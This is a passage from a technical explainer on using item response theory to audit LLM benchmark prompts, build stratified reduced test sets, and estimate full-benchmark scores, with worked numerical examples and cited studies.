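The term q(1 − q) is the error due to chance. It remains even if the prediction is exactly right, and it is largest, at 0.25, when the model is as likely to pass as to fail. The term (q − p)² is misfit, the error from predicting the wrong probability. Log-loss also splits into a part that depends only on q and a penalty that is zero when p equals q.

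The expected gap alone cannot separate chance from misfit. If q and p are both 0.5, the expected gap is 0.25, all of it from chance. If q is 0.9 and p is 0.5, it is still 0.25, but 0.09 comes from chance and 0.16 from misfit. A low error is also ambiguous, because it can come from a prompt that sorts the models cleanly, like A, or from one that no model ever fails, like B.

If the predictions are right, the chance part of the error, q(1 − q), equals P(1 − P), which under the Rasch model is the prompt's Fisher information about the language model's ability. The most informative prompts are then the ones with the least predictable answers, so their expected error is necessarily high.

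Separating chance from misfit takes more than one answer per ability level. Vidal suggests asking a model the same question several times and comparing the share of passes with the predicted probability. This fails when a model runs at temperature zero, because it gives much the same answer every time, so its own q is 0 or 1 and the chance part vanishes. In that case it makes more sense to define q as the share of models of a given ability that pass the prompt. An evaluator with a large pool can estimate this share by grouping models of similar ability. If 20 models have a predicted pass probability of about 0.82 and only 6 of them pass, q is about 0.3 and the misfit is (0.3 − 0.82)², or 0.27. If 16 had passed, q would be about 0.8 and almost all of the expected error would be due to chance.

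Averaging over many prompts hides both parts. Spagliardi and colleagues found that their fitted 2PL predicted the observed safety scores with a typical error of at most 0.04. But even a perfect Rasch model with an average squared gap of 0.17 is typically off by about 0.41, the square root of 0.17, on a single answer. Over 1,000 independent answers these errors mostly cancel, and the error in the pass rate falls to about 0.013. A good match on total scores is therefore weak evidence about any one prompt.

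### Dividing by the variance of the answers

Raw error mixes how unpredictable a prompt is with how evenly it divides the models. Dividing by the variance of the answers removes much of the second effect. For pass-or-fail answers the variance is r(1 − r), where r is the prompt's pass rate, and it equals the error of somebody who ignored ability and predicted r for every model. The relative score is

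1 − error / variance

The score is 1 when the predictions are perfect, 0 when using ability predicts no better than the pass rate alone, and negative when it predicts worse.

Prompts A and C both have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A's relative score is 1 − 0.07/0.24, about 0.70, and C's is 1 − 0.33/0.24, about −0.36. B's variance is zero, so its score is undefined and the prompt has to be removed. A prompt that only one model in a hundred fails has a defined score, but its variance is only about 0.01 and the score depends almost entirely on that one model's answer.

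If the evaluator uses held-out errors, the pass rate in the comparison must also exclude the model being predicted. In the example, this gives 0.63 for A and −0.25 for C.

If the latent-trait model is right, the relative score estimates the share of the variance in the answers that ability explains. The total variance is the average of P(1 − P), which is due to chance, plus the variance of P across models, which is due to ability. For a prompt of difficulty −0.5 and these five models, the two parts are 0.168 and 0.075, so a prompt that followed the Rasch curve exactly would score about 0.31 in the long run. Prompt A's score of 0.70 is far higher, as expected for a prompt steeper than the Rasch model allows, although five answers are too few to be sure.

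### Infit and outfit

Practitioners of Rasch measurement have used statistics built from the same squared gaps for decades. Linacre and Wright (1994), in *Dichotomous Infit and Outfit Mean-Square Fit Statistics*, define two of them. In the notation used here they are

infit = Σₘ (xₘ − Pₘ)² / Σₘ Pₘ(1 − Pₘ)

outfit = (1/M) Σₘ (xₘ − Pₘ)² / (Pₘ(1 − Pₘ))

Infit is the total squared gap divided by the total that chance alone would produce. Outfit does this division for each answer separately and then averages the results. Both have an expected value of 1. A value above 1 means the answers are noisier than the Rasch model predicts, and a value below 1 means they are more orderly.

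| Prompt | Error | Relative score | Infit | Outfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.003 | undefined | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.33 | −0.36 | 1.94 | 2.05 |

Infit and outfit weight prediction errors differently. Outfit divides each squared error by its own P(1 − P), which is tiny when a prompt is far from a model's level. One surprising answer, such as a very weak model passing a very hard prompt, can therefore raise outfit sharply while barely changing infit. Linacre and Wright illustrate this with one person's answers to 16 questions sorted from easy to hard. The Rasch formula depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so the same figures apply to one prompt answered by 16 models sorted from strong to weak.

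| Pattern, read as one prompt and 16 models | Infit | Outfit |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed results only near the prompt's difficulty, as the Rasch model predicts | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Very high discrimination | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Low discrimination | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Clean split, except that the weakest model passes | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Fully reversed, with only the weaker half passing | 4.3 | 12.6 |

Infit and outfit are below 1 for prompts with high discrimination and above 1 for prompts with low discrimination. A single lucky pass by the weakest model has no noticeable effect on infit but nearly quadruples outfit.

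Linacre (2002), in *What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?*, classifies values from 0.5 to 1.5 as productive for measurement, those from 1.5 to 2.0 as unproductive, and those above 2.0 as distorting the scale, though one or two answers may cause a value that high. A prompt below 0.5 is less productive but does not distort the scale. By these ranges, C is a candidate for removal. A, which sorted the models perfectly, also falls outside the productive range.

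Linacre and Wright defend that verdict on tidy patterns. Suppose every model above some ability passes a prompt and every model below it fails, and split the models at that point. The prompt looks infinitely easy for the strong half and infinitely hard for the weak half, so the two halves give incompatible estimates of its difficulty. Linacre and Wright still advise working through the high values first, since low ones reduce precision without changing what a measure means. Another common explanation for low values is that the questions depend on one another. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which describes a new physics test, notes that this can make answers too predictable.

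Cut-offs for infit and outfit differ between studies. The quantum computing test kept all its questions, with infit values from 0.88 to 1.18 and outfit values from 0.70 to 1.29, but its developers note that physics education researchers disagree about the acceptable range. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) uses a limit of 1.30 and also checks the stricter 1.1 recommended for samples above 1,000. Benchmarks usually have far fewer than 1,000 models, so infit and outfit vary more by chance, and a limit of 1.1 would flag many sound prompts.

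### Two opposite ways to read the score

An evaluator who wants informative prompts might choose those with the highest raw error, because they take high error to mean that nobody could have predicted the answers. One who wants discriminative prompts might choose those with the lowest relative error, because they take low relative error to mean that the answers are in line with ability. In the example, the first rule selects C and the second selects A.

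The argument for choosing prompts with high error relies on the link between chance and Fisher information, which holds only for the error that a correct Rasch model *expects*. This expected error is 0.168 for both A and C, which have the same predictions, and 0.035 for B. Ranking by expected error therefore correctly places A and C above B, and ties A with C. The error that the evaluator observes also includes misfit, which puts C first. High error is therefore a good sign after an audit has removed the faulty prompts, or when the evaluator calculates it from the predictions without using the answers.

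*SSP-Bench* (2026), a framework for generating safety, security and privacy tests, uses a similar idea. It scores each candidate prompt by r(1 − r), the variance of the answers across models, and notes that this resembles the core of Fisher information. It then picks a set of prompts that does well on variance, difficulty, diversity and novelty. The variance score filters out trivial prompts like B, but it gives A and C the same 0.24 because it ignores which models passed.

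The link between error and information also depends on the prompts having equal discriminations. Under the 2PL, information is a²P(1 − P) but the part of the error due to chance is still P(1 − P), so prompts with a high *a* have both low error and high information. The next table shows this for the same five models, three prompts of difficulty 0, and a 2PL that predicts every probability correctly.

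| Discrimination a | Average expected error | Total Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 3.11 |

Ranking these prompts by expected error would put the least informative one first. Large differences in steepness, or discrimination, are normal on real benchmarks if the results of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are typical, since they found roughly tenfold differences on all eight of theirs. High expected error is therefore a reliable guide to how informative prompts are only when they are about equally steep.

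Low relative error is the better sign of discrimination, but like the point-biserial correlation, it assumes that the benchmark measures one ability. Sound algebra prompts therefore score poorly on a benchmark that is mostly law. Dropping them would leave a reduced set that ranks models well by legal skill but poorly estimates the full score of any model that is unusually good or bad at algebra.

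The other reservation is about coverage, because relative error, like the correlation, favours prompts that split the pool near the middle. A prompt that only the strongest of the five models passes gets about 0.59, against 0.70 for A. Both reservations are reasons to use the score to divide the prompts into groups and draw from every group, instead of taking only the best-scoring prompts.

### Prediction error in published selection methods

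No published method seems to rank prompts by a latent-trait model's observed prediction error and build a reduced set from the ranking. The score described here is derived from the fit statistics of Rasch measurement, and no direct test shows how well it selects prompts. Several methods use prediction error in related ways.

The nearest is Factorized Active Querying, from Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*. They fit a latent-trait model to past results, with a list of abilities for each language model and a matching list of requirements for each prompt, and use it to predict the new model's chance p of passing each prompt. If those chances were exactly right, they prove, the most precise estimate of the full score would come from drawing prompts at random with probability proportional to

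√(p(1 − p))

A prompt's score is the square root of the expected squared gap between p, the predicted probability of a correct answer, and the actual result, or √(p(1 − p)). Each prompt adds p(1 − p) divided by its chance of selection to the variance of the estimate, so selecting prompts in proportion to this score minimizes the variance for a given number of prompts. A prompt with p = 0.5 is five times as likely to enter the set as one with p = 0.99, and 1.7 times as likely as one with p = 0.9.

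The rule favours prompts with high expected error, so a wrong answer key affects it only by distorting the fitted prediction. The expected error also depends on the new model, so the preferred prompts change as its answers come in. Wu and colleagues combine the rule with a preference for prompts that quickly reveal the new model's abilities. On two collections of benchmarks, they matched the precision of uniform random sampling with up to five times fewer prompts. This reduction is not due to the sampling rule alone, because the method also corrects its estimate for errors in the predictions.

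*Active Evaluation Acquisition for Efficient LLM Benchmarking* (2024) uses prediction error to score sets of prompts. One of its methods starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the prompt that most reduces the error in predicting existing models' results on all the remaining prompts. The method chooses a prompt for how well its answer predicts the others, regardless of the error on the prompt itself. This protects against a faulty prompt like C, whose answers would predict little, and against near-duplicates, since the second copy would remove almost no further error. But a prompt has no fixed score, because its value depends on which prompts are already in the set.

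In MetaEval, Wang and colleagues choose prompts by clustering the prompts' fitted parameters. They use prediction error only afterwards, to decide how to weight the fitted model's predictions against the plain pass rate in the final estimate.

### Audits that look for faulty prompts

High prediction error has worked much better as a warning of defective prompts than as a criterion for selecting prompts. *MTEB-BR* (2026), a Portuguese benchmark for models that turn text into numerical vectors, lists selecting items and using misfit to flag data-quality problems as separate uses of a latent-trait model. Most of the recent evidence concerns flagging data-quality problems.

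Misfit to the Rasch model identifies defective questions better than disagreement among models does. Truong and colleagues tested correlation-based signals derived from the Rasch model on 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which earlier reviewers had labelled invalid. For comparison, they ranked the same questions by the variance of the models' results and by Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement. Their signals found considerably more of the invalid questions for the same amount of checking. Models may disagree on a question simply because it is of medium difficulty, and the Rasch model predicts that disagreement. But each signal also missed some invalid questions, and the share of invalid questions fell quickly further down the list. Such defects can affect rankings. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom on GSM8K before the revision to second from the top after it.

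Land and Bikel's test for wrong answer keys compares a curve that rises with ability and one that falls. A prompt's score is the log-loss of the rising curve minus that of the falling curve, averaged over the models. A hard prompt with a correct key gets a negative score, because the few models that pass it are strong and the rising curve fits them better. Raw error would handle this case poorly, since many strong models fail hard prompts too. A strong language model reviewed the answers and judged that 81% of the 874 prompts with a positive score had a wrong key or no single right answer, compared with 3% of the rest.

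Their procedure also addresses a weakness in the basic method, which lets faulty prompts influence the ability estimates used to detect them. Land and Bikel first estimated abilities from the 16,300 prompts that correlated clearly with the rest of their benchmark, then held those abilities fixed while fitting curves to all 19,164 prompts. The fitted curves predicted held-out answers well overall, and the remaining misfit was concentrated in the parts of the benchmarks with the most wrong answer keys.

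Prompts can misfit even when their answer keys are correct. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* examined a task from bAbI, an older set of reasoning puzzles, in which a model must deduce which animal another animal fears. The questions fell into three clusters according to how models answered them, and the clusters followed the correct answer. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" were in one cluster, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" were in another. Part of the models' results came from a tendency to name certain animals, so the task was partly measuring something other than deduction. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) studies misfit by fitting a Rasch model to the judgements of people and of language models, then comparing which cases remain unexpectedly hard for each group.

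An unusual model can also cause high error. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible in only some parts of a safety test. A statistic that adds up the unexpected answers in a model's row caught at least 80% of these models while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary ones. In a small pool, one such row would raise the error of many sound prompts. Unusual models can also lower the error of faulty prompts. Land and Bikel found a model, trained to rate other models' answers, that agreed with wrong answer keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Contaminated training data is one possible explanation. A pool with several models like it would make faulty prompts look better than they are.

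All of these statistics flag prompts for a person to read, and the right fix varies. In one of Vidal's examples, a question asks for the number of passengers, but the answer key gives 583, the total killed including the crew, so a model that reads carefully is marked wrong. Correcting the key would make the prompt useful. An evaluator who corrects or drops a prompt should also recompute the existing models' full scores, because otherwise the reduced set would be predicting scores that still count the old key.

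## Why sample across the range of scores instead of taking the top prompts?

The quickest way to build a reduced set from scored prompts is to keep the 100 with the highest scores. Such a set can rank models well, but a model's pass rate on it is a poor estimate of its score on the full benchmark. Stratified sampling divides the range of prompt scores into bands and draws prompts at random from every band, including the lowest. This leaves out some highly discriminative prompts, but the resulting estimate is right on average even if the latent-trait model behind the prompt scores is wrong.

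### What goes wrong with the top prompts

Suppose a benchmark has 500 easy prompts, 300 medium ones and 200 hard ones. A new model would pass 95% of the easy prompts, 50% of the medium ones and 10% of the hard ones, so its full-benchmark score is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.645

Correlation with the rest of the score and relative prediction error both favour prompts that split the existing models roughly in half, so the top 100 might all be medium prompts. The new model would pass about 50 of them, and an evaluator who reported 50% would be 14.5 points too low. Running all 300 medium prompts would give the same wrong answer, because the error comes from the choice of prompts, not from chance. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) warns of this problem with prompts chosen for their Fisher information. These prompts are informative but not representative,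 so their raw pass rate may not match the benchmark's.

The top prompts may also come mostly from a few subjects. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) points out that choosing the prompts on which models' scores vary most, over the whole benchmark at once, can represent the tasks unequally. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) compared a highest-variance set with other sets on how well they separated models, how hard they were, how far apart the average scores were, and how closely the ranking matched that of the whole collection. The highest-variance set did not do consistently well on these measures.

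Top prompts also repeat one another. If a benchmark contains five versions of a question and one of them has a high score, the other four probably do too, so the reduced set uses five places for nearly the same question. In a variant of their one-at-a-time selection, Spagliardi and colleagues divided the prompts into four groups by difficulty and picked from each group in turn, so that the set covered the whole range of difficulty.

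Sorting also favours prompts whose scores are too high by luck. Suppose all 1,000 prompts have a true correlation of 0.3 with the rest of the score, and the evaluator estimates these correlations from 25 models. With so few models, the estimates would vary enough that the 50 highest would average about 0.6, although those prompts are no better than the others.

Ranking prompts by raw prediction error puts faulty ones at the top, while ranking by discrimination tends to put them at the bottom, where *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* also found many wrong labels. A published full-benchmark score counts the faulty prompts too, so a set that excludes them estimates the score on a cleaner benchmark. To reproduce the published score, an evaluator has to keep the faulty prompts in the pool and give them a chance of being selected.

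Taking the top prompts does less harm to rankings. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), sets of 100 prompts chosen to separate models reproduced the ranking of the Qwen3 models exactly on five benchmarks and almost exactly on a sixth, but those models had also been used to choose the prompts. When other models were used instead, the Kendall correlation on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell to between 0.72 and 0.75.

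### Drawing from every band

The stratified procedure has six steps:

1. Score every prompt from the existing models' answers, for instance by its prediction error relative to the variance of the answers.
2. Sort the prompts by score and cut the list into bands.
3. If the benchmark mixes subjects or difficulties, split each band again by subject or difficulty, and treat every combination as a band of its own.
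4. Decide how many prompts to take from each band before running the new model, with at least two per band.
5. Draw that number at random from each band, without replacement.
6. Run the new model on these prompts, multiply its pass rate in each band by the band's share of the benchmark, and add up the results.

In symbols, the estimate is

ŝ = Σₕ Wₕ p̂ₕ, with Wₕ = Nₕ / N

Here Nₕ is the number of prompts in band h, N is the number in the whole benchmark, and p̂ₕ is the new model's pass rate on the prompts drawn from band h. The variance of the estimate is

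Var(ŝ) = Σₕ Wₕ² × (Sₕ² / nₕ) × (1 − nₕ / Nₕ)

where nₕ is the number of prompts drawn and Sₕ² is the variance of the model's answers in the band, roughly pₕ(1 − pₕ) for a true pass rate of pₕ. The last factor is the finite-population correction. It shrinks the variance as the draw uses up more of the band, and reaches zero when the evaluator runs every prompt in it. The example below leaves it out. With 100 prompts from 1,000 it would lower the standard errors by about 5%.

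### The example with 1,000 prompts

Suppose the evaluator can run only 100 of the 1,000 prompts above. If they draw a simple random sample, ignoring the bands, the variance of the pass rate is 0.645 × 0.355 / 100. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.048, or 4.8 points.

Proportional allocation gives each band the same share of the sample as it has of the benchmark, so it draws 50 easy prompts, 30 medium ones and 20 hard ones. The variance becomes

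(0.5 × 0.0475 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.09) / 100 = 0.1168 / 100

which is a standard error of 3.4 points. The gain comes from removing one source of luck. A simple random sample might happen to contain 58 easy prompts, which would raise the pass rate of any model. Of the total variance of 0.229 per answer, 0.112 comes from differences between the bands, and fixing the number per band eliminates that part. A simple random sample would need about 196 prompts to do as well.

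Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, draws more prompts where the answers are less predictable:

nₕ = n × WₕSₕ / Σⱼ WⱼSⱼ

The standard deviations Sₕ are 0.218, 0.5 and 0.3, so the products WₕSₕ are 0.109, 0.150 and 0.060. Dividing 100 prompts in proportion to these products gives 34, 47 and 19, and the standard error falls to 3.2 points.

| Design | Easy | Medium | Hard | Standard error |
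|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 50 | about 30 | about 20 | 4.8 points |
| Proportional allocation | 50 | 30 | 20 | 3.4 points |
| Equal numbers | 33 | 33 | 34 | 3.4 points |
| Neyman allocation | 34 | 47 | 19 | 3.2 points |

Most of the improvement comes from having bands at all. The choice among the three allocations changes the standard error by only 0.2 points.

The estimate needs weights when the number of prompts sampled from each difficulty group is not proportional to the group's size. On the Neyman sample, the new model would pass about 58 of the 100 prompts, 7 points below its true score. The weighted estimate corrects this by counting each easy prompt as 500/34, or about 15, benchmark prompts, each medium prompt as about 6, and each hard prompt as about 11.

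### Why a wrong latent-trait model does not bias the estimate

The weighted estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the sets the evaluator might have drawn equals the full-benchmark score. Every prompt in a band is equally likely to be drawn, so the band's sample pass rate equals its true pass rate on average. Every prompt belongs to exactly one band, so multiplying the true pass rates by the bands' shares and adding them up gives the full-benchmark score.

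This argument doesn't depend on the latent-trait model, which only sets the boundaries between bands. If the model puts some hard prompts in the easy band by mistake, the answers there vary more and the standard error rises, but a random draw from the band still includes those prompts at the right rate. In the worst case, the prompt scores are useless, all three bands have a pass rate near 0.645, and the standard error under proportional allocation is 4.8 points, the same as for a simple random sample.

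Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested stratified sampling on a related problem, estimating the average human judgement of a set of model answers. A machine judge had scored every answer, but only some could get a human label. They divided the answers into ten bands by machine score, revealed the human labels for a quarter of the answers, and compared the resulting estimate with the average over all of them. On three collections of human preferences, unstratified samples had squared errors 7% to 62% larger than stratified samples with proportional allocation. For one question-answering system, the unstratified squared error was nearly three times the stratified one. In the worst case, where they made the machine scores useless by shuffling them or giving every answer the same score, stratified samples did about as well as unstratified ones.

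The guarantee holds only if the evaluator decides how many prompts to draw from each band before seeing the new model's answers. Otherwise a band's early answers can affect how many more prompts the evaluator draws from it, and so how much those answers count in the band's average. Liu and colleagues found that when a pilot round was used to set the later sample sizes this way, simply averaging all the labels could bias the estimate by up to 1.8 points.

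Unbiasedness also means only that the estimate is right on average over many possible draws, while a team usually draws one set and uses it for every later model. If that set contains unusually hard prompts, the estimates for nearly all of those models will be too low. The team can check the set on the existing models, whose full scores it knows, but if it redraws until the set fits those models, the set is no longer random.

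The evaluator also has to estimate the standard error from the same small sample. If all the sampled prompts in a band pass, the estimated variance for that band is zero, so the reported uncertainty is too small even though the estimate itself remains unbiased. With 34 prompts from a band with a true pass rate of 95%, this happens about 17% of the time.

### Choosing the bands

Bands improve precision only if the new model's pass rate differs from one band to the next. Difficulty bands usually meet this condition, but bands of prediction error may not, because raw prediction error is low for both very easy and very hard prompts. In the example, a low-error band might combine the 500 easy prompts with the 200 hard ones. Its pass rate would be 71%, and results within it would vary almost as much as in the whole benchmark. With 100 prompts, the standard error would be 4.7 points, hardly better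 than ignoring the bands. Splitting the low-error band by difficulty brings the standard error back to 3.4 points, which is the main reason to cross prediction error with difficulty.

Crossing subjects with difficulty levels multiplies the number of bands, so a small budget leaves few labels for each. On one of their collections, Liu and colleagues divided four groups of tasks into ten bands each. With 100 labels, 30 of the 40 bands received only two. Five bands per group gave a smaller error. A benchmark with 20 subjects and five difficulty levels has 100 bands, so a budget of 100 prompts would leave one per band and no way to estimate the variance within any of them. Merging similar subjects first is more sensible.

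A set that covers the range evenly serves a different purpose from one that estimates the benchmark. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) removes prompts from levels of difficulty where a benchmark has too many, until the rest are spread evenly. This is meant to produce a ranking that agrees better with other benchmarks in the same domain, and the pass rate on the pruned set is not intended to match the pass rate on the full benchmark. In the example, 100 prompts from each band would give the model a pass rate of about 52%.

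*A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a reduced set of 2,088 texts, 174 from each of 12 clusters. The pattern of accuracy across the detectors was similar to that on the full benchmark, but several detectors scored higher on the reduced set. Taking equal numbers from each cluster may explain the higher scores. Clusters rarely have equal sizes, so equal numbers without weights would change the mix of easy and hard texts.

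### When unequal numbers backfire

Neyman allocation requires the standard deviation of the new model's answers in each band, which the evaluator has to guess from the existing models. A bad guess can make the estimate less precise than proportional allocation would. Suppose the evaluator keeps the 34, 47 and 19 prompts from the example but tests a weaker model, such as an early checkpoint, that passes 70% of the easy prompts, 20% of the medium ones and 2% of the hard ones. Most of the uncertainty is now in the easy band, which has too few prompts. The standard error is 4.3 points, compared with 4.0 for proportional allocation.

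Liu and colleagues saw larger changes in error on real data when they used the machine judge's confidence to set the number of human labels per band. The squared error fell for 13 of 19 question-answering systems, by as much as 49.5%, but rose by up to 71.7% for others. For the system with the largest increase, the judge was almost certain about the answers in its highest band, although people had accepted only 77% of them. The rule therefore cut the number of human labels in that band from 25 to 5.

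More accurate estimates of individual systems did not always lead to better choices between them. With 250 labels per system, proportional allocation identified the best of the 19 systems in 99.1% of simulated evaluations, compared with 97.2% for confidence-based allocation. With 100 labels, the wrong system came out on top in 10.1% of evaluations under proportional allocation and 14.2% under confidence-based allocation. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation. It also suits a reduced set that will be used for many models, since no unequal allocation can be best for all of them.

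### Picking the best prompt in each band

Many published designs divide the prompts into bands and keep the most discriminative ones in each band instead of drawing at random. This prevents the selected prompts from clustering at one difficulty. But the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, because the other prompts can never be selected and no weighting can make up for their absence.

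Taking only the top prompts makes strong models look better than they are and weak models look worse. Suppose a group of prompts all have the same difficulty, but half have a discrimination of 3 and half have 0.5. A model one unit above that difficulty passes 95% of the high-discrimination prompts and 62% of the others, or 79% of the group. A model one unit below passes 5% of the high-discrimination prompts and 21% of the group. A set containing only the high-discrimination prompts would therefore give estimates of 95% and 5% instead of 79% and 21%. It would rank the two models correctly but exaggerate the gap between them, and a larger set of equally discriminative prompts would have the same bias.

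Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used this design to choose the public part of *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of tasks that most people find easy. They wrote 136 seed prompts and three variants of each, 544 prompts in total, and wanted to publish about a fifth and keep the rest private. To choose that fifth, they fitted a 2PL to 84,864 answers from 26 combinations of model and reasoning effort, each of which had attempted every prompt six times. They divided the seeds into difficulty strata within each task category and kept the top 20% by discrimination in each stratum. This left 28 seeds, or 112 prompts including variants.

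Kelly and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.97 between this subset and the whole benchmark. They do not state which models they ranked or which of the benchmark's several measures they used. If they ranked the same 26 combinations whose answers guided the selection, the correlation is probably too high for new models. Even if the figure is accurate, a correlation of 0.97 among 26 entries allows ranks to shift typically by nearly two places. That matters for the leading models, because the top five all pass between 96% and 98% of the prompts on a single attempt.

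The set is also less informative than 112 independent prompts, because the four prompts in each family are related. For the top 12 models, Kelly and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.09 to 0.20 between results within a family. With that correlation, the usual formula for clustered samples makes the 112 prompts about as informative as 70 to 88 independent ones.

MADQA, a benchmark for agents that answer questions about a collection of 800 PDF documents, has a test set chosen in a similar way. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) describes how the developers used answers from 16 models to select 500 of the 2,250 questions. They reserved 100 places for questions that at most one model got right, so that the test would stay hard as models improved. They sorted the other questions into nine difficulty bins by pass rate and took those with the highest corrected point-biserial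 correlation from each bin.

The Spearman correlation with the full benchmark was above 0.85. Among 16 models, a correlation of 0.85 means that a model's rank typically differs by about two and a half places. A rough calculation from the models' overall scores suggests that 500 random questions would probably have exceeded 0.9, so the reported bound is not evidence that the selection improved the ranking. The 100 reserved questions may be one reason, since they hardly separate today's models. They also make the test harder than the full benchmark, so its raw pass rate should not be used as an estimate of the full score. This design makes more sense for keeping a test useful for years than for reproducing the score.

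She and Lin used a less extreme rule to choose from the 519 questions in their analytics agent's benchmark, which takes about three hours to run. They fitted a Rasch model to 287 earlier runs, sorted the questions by difficulty and cut the list into equal bands, one for each question they wanted to keep. From each band they took the question closest to the middle and weighted it by the band's share of the benchmark. This choice is not random either, so the guarantee does not apply, but a question from the middle of a band is less likely to distort the estimate than the most discriminative one.

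On 287 later runs, 100 such questions gave an average error of 2.7 points, compared with 2.9 for random questions. With 200 questions, the errors were 1.4 and 1.8. These figures use the Rasch model's predictions for the skipped questions, which made little difference here. She and Lin also tried two methods that clustered the questions and took the one nearest the centre of each cluster. With 200 or more questions, both did worse than random selection. They suspect that the runs, all from versions of one agent, had too few distinct patterns of answers to support reliable clusters. Taking the central question depends on the clusters being good, but picking at random from the same clusters would have stayed unbiased.

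An evaluator can include more sharp prompts without losing the guarantee. Suppose the medium band of 300 prompts contains 100 sharp ones and 200 blunt ones. The evaluator can split it into these two bands, draw 30 of the sharp prompts and 17 of the blunt ones, and weight each answer by the number of prompts it stands for, which is about 3 for a sharp prompt and 12 for a blunt one. This favors sharp prompts while still giving every prompt some chance of selection. The standard error will be larger, however, if the new model's answers to the blunt prompts vary a lot.

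### Testing the bands on different models

The models that define the bands are rarely the ones an evaluator later wants to test. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi et al., 2026) examines what happens when the two differ. Its benchmark asks a model whether a bank transfer is part of a money-laundering scheme. Of its two test collections, the one with more illicit cases has 1,015,669 transfers, of which only 1,251 are illicit, and each transfer requires its own prompt. A simple random sample of a few thousand would contain about four illicit transfers.

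Nitarach and colleagues therefore kept all the illicit transfers and sampled the legitimate ones. Machine-learning programs trained to detect laundering had already scored every transfer. The team kept all 363 legitimate transfers scored as fairly suspicious, divided the remaining million or so into three difficulty groups and drew 713 from each. Each drawn transfer in the easier groups has a weight of about 470, the inverse of its chance of selection. The final set has 3,753 prompts, 1/271 of the full collection. The weighted counts of correct and incorrect flags are unbiased for the same reason as before.

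To test the bands on a different predictor, they used two decision-tree programs, LightGBM and XGBoost. They built the bands from one program's scores, evaluated the other on 500 separate draws, and then swapped the roles. They estimated F1, which combines the share of flagged transfers that are illicit with the share of illicit transfers that the program flags. Across both collections and both directions, the typical error was between 0.0 and 2.6 points. Drawing the legitimate transfers uniformly, with the same number of prompts and correct weights, gave errors of 4.4 to 7.4 points.

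Difficulty groups alone did not produce this gain. With three groups but no separate band for suspicious transfers, the errors were 4.5 to 7.6 points, about the same as for uniform drawing. False alarms were rare and concentrated among the few hundred most suspicious transfers. If the sample includes none of them, the estimate contains no false alarms, and if it includes one, that one counts as about 400. Keeping all the suspicious transfers removes this source of error, while sorting the rest by difficulty does little to reduce it.

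The test covers only closely related programs, since both used the same features of the data. The confidence intervals were also 27 to 55 points wide, because Nitarach and colleagues made them deliberately cautious. They also ran seven language models on the reduced set. These behaved very differently from the decision trees and flagged a large share of the legitimate transfers, including ones in the easy groups. A band of transfers that decision trees score as suspicious does little to help measure such errors, although the weighted counts are still unbiased.

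On the larger set of illicit cases, the weights lowered the language models' F1 scores from 41–51% to 0.23–0.25%, about the same as flagging every transfer. A program that flags every transfer has an F1 of 0.25% on the full collection, but 50% on the reduced set, where a third of the transfers are illicit.

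## How is the full-benchmark result recovered from the small set?

Choosing the prompts and turning a new model's answers into a full-benchmark estimate are separate steps, and improving either can make the estimate more accurate. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) sorted earlier methods by what they do at each step. They then kept the prompts chosen by two older methods but used a form of regression to estimate the full-benchmark result. This gave better estimates from the same answers, except when there were very few existing models to learn from.

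### Four recovery rules

The benchmark in the last section's example has 500 easy, 300 medium and 200 hard prompts, and the new model's score on the full benchmark is 64.5%. Suppose the evaluator runs the model on a reduced set of 34 easy, 47 medium and 19 hard prompts, and the model passes 62 of the 100. The last two columns of the table cover the 900 prompts outside the set and include the average pass probability a fitted latent-trait model predicts for them.

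| Band | Prompts in benchmark | Prompts in set | Passes | Unseen prompts | Mean predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 34 | 32 | 466 | 0.95 |
| Medium | 300 | 47 | 28 | 253 | 0.52 |
| Hard | 200 | 19 | 2 | 181 | 0.085 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 62 | 900 | 0.655 |

The plain mean is the pass rate on the set, 62%. It is 2.5 points too low because the set has a smaller share of easy prompts than the full benchmark.

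The weighted mean counts each answer by the number of benchmark prompts it stands for, as in stratified sampling:

0.5 × 32/34 + 0.3 × 28/47 + 0.2 × 2/19 = 0.670

This rule is right on average over many draws, but here its estimate is 2.5 points too high because the model happened to pass 60% of the medium prompts in the set, when it would pass only half of all 300.

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, introduced a rule that uses the latent-trait model, called performance-IRT or p-IRT:

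1. Keep the prompt parameters fixed and estimate the new model's ability from its answers on the reduced set.
2. Use that ability to compute the pass probability for every unseen prompt.
3. Add these probabilities to the actual number of passes and divide by the size of the benchmark.

In the example, this gives

(62 + 900 × 0.655) / 1,000 = 651.5 / 1,000 = 65.2%

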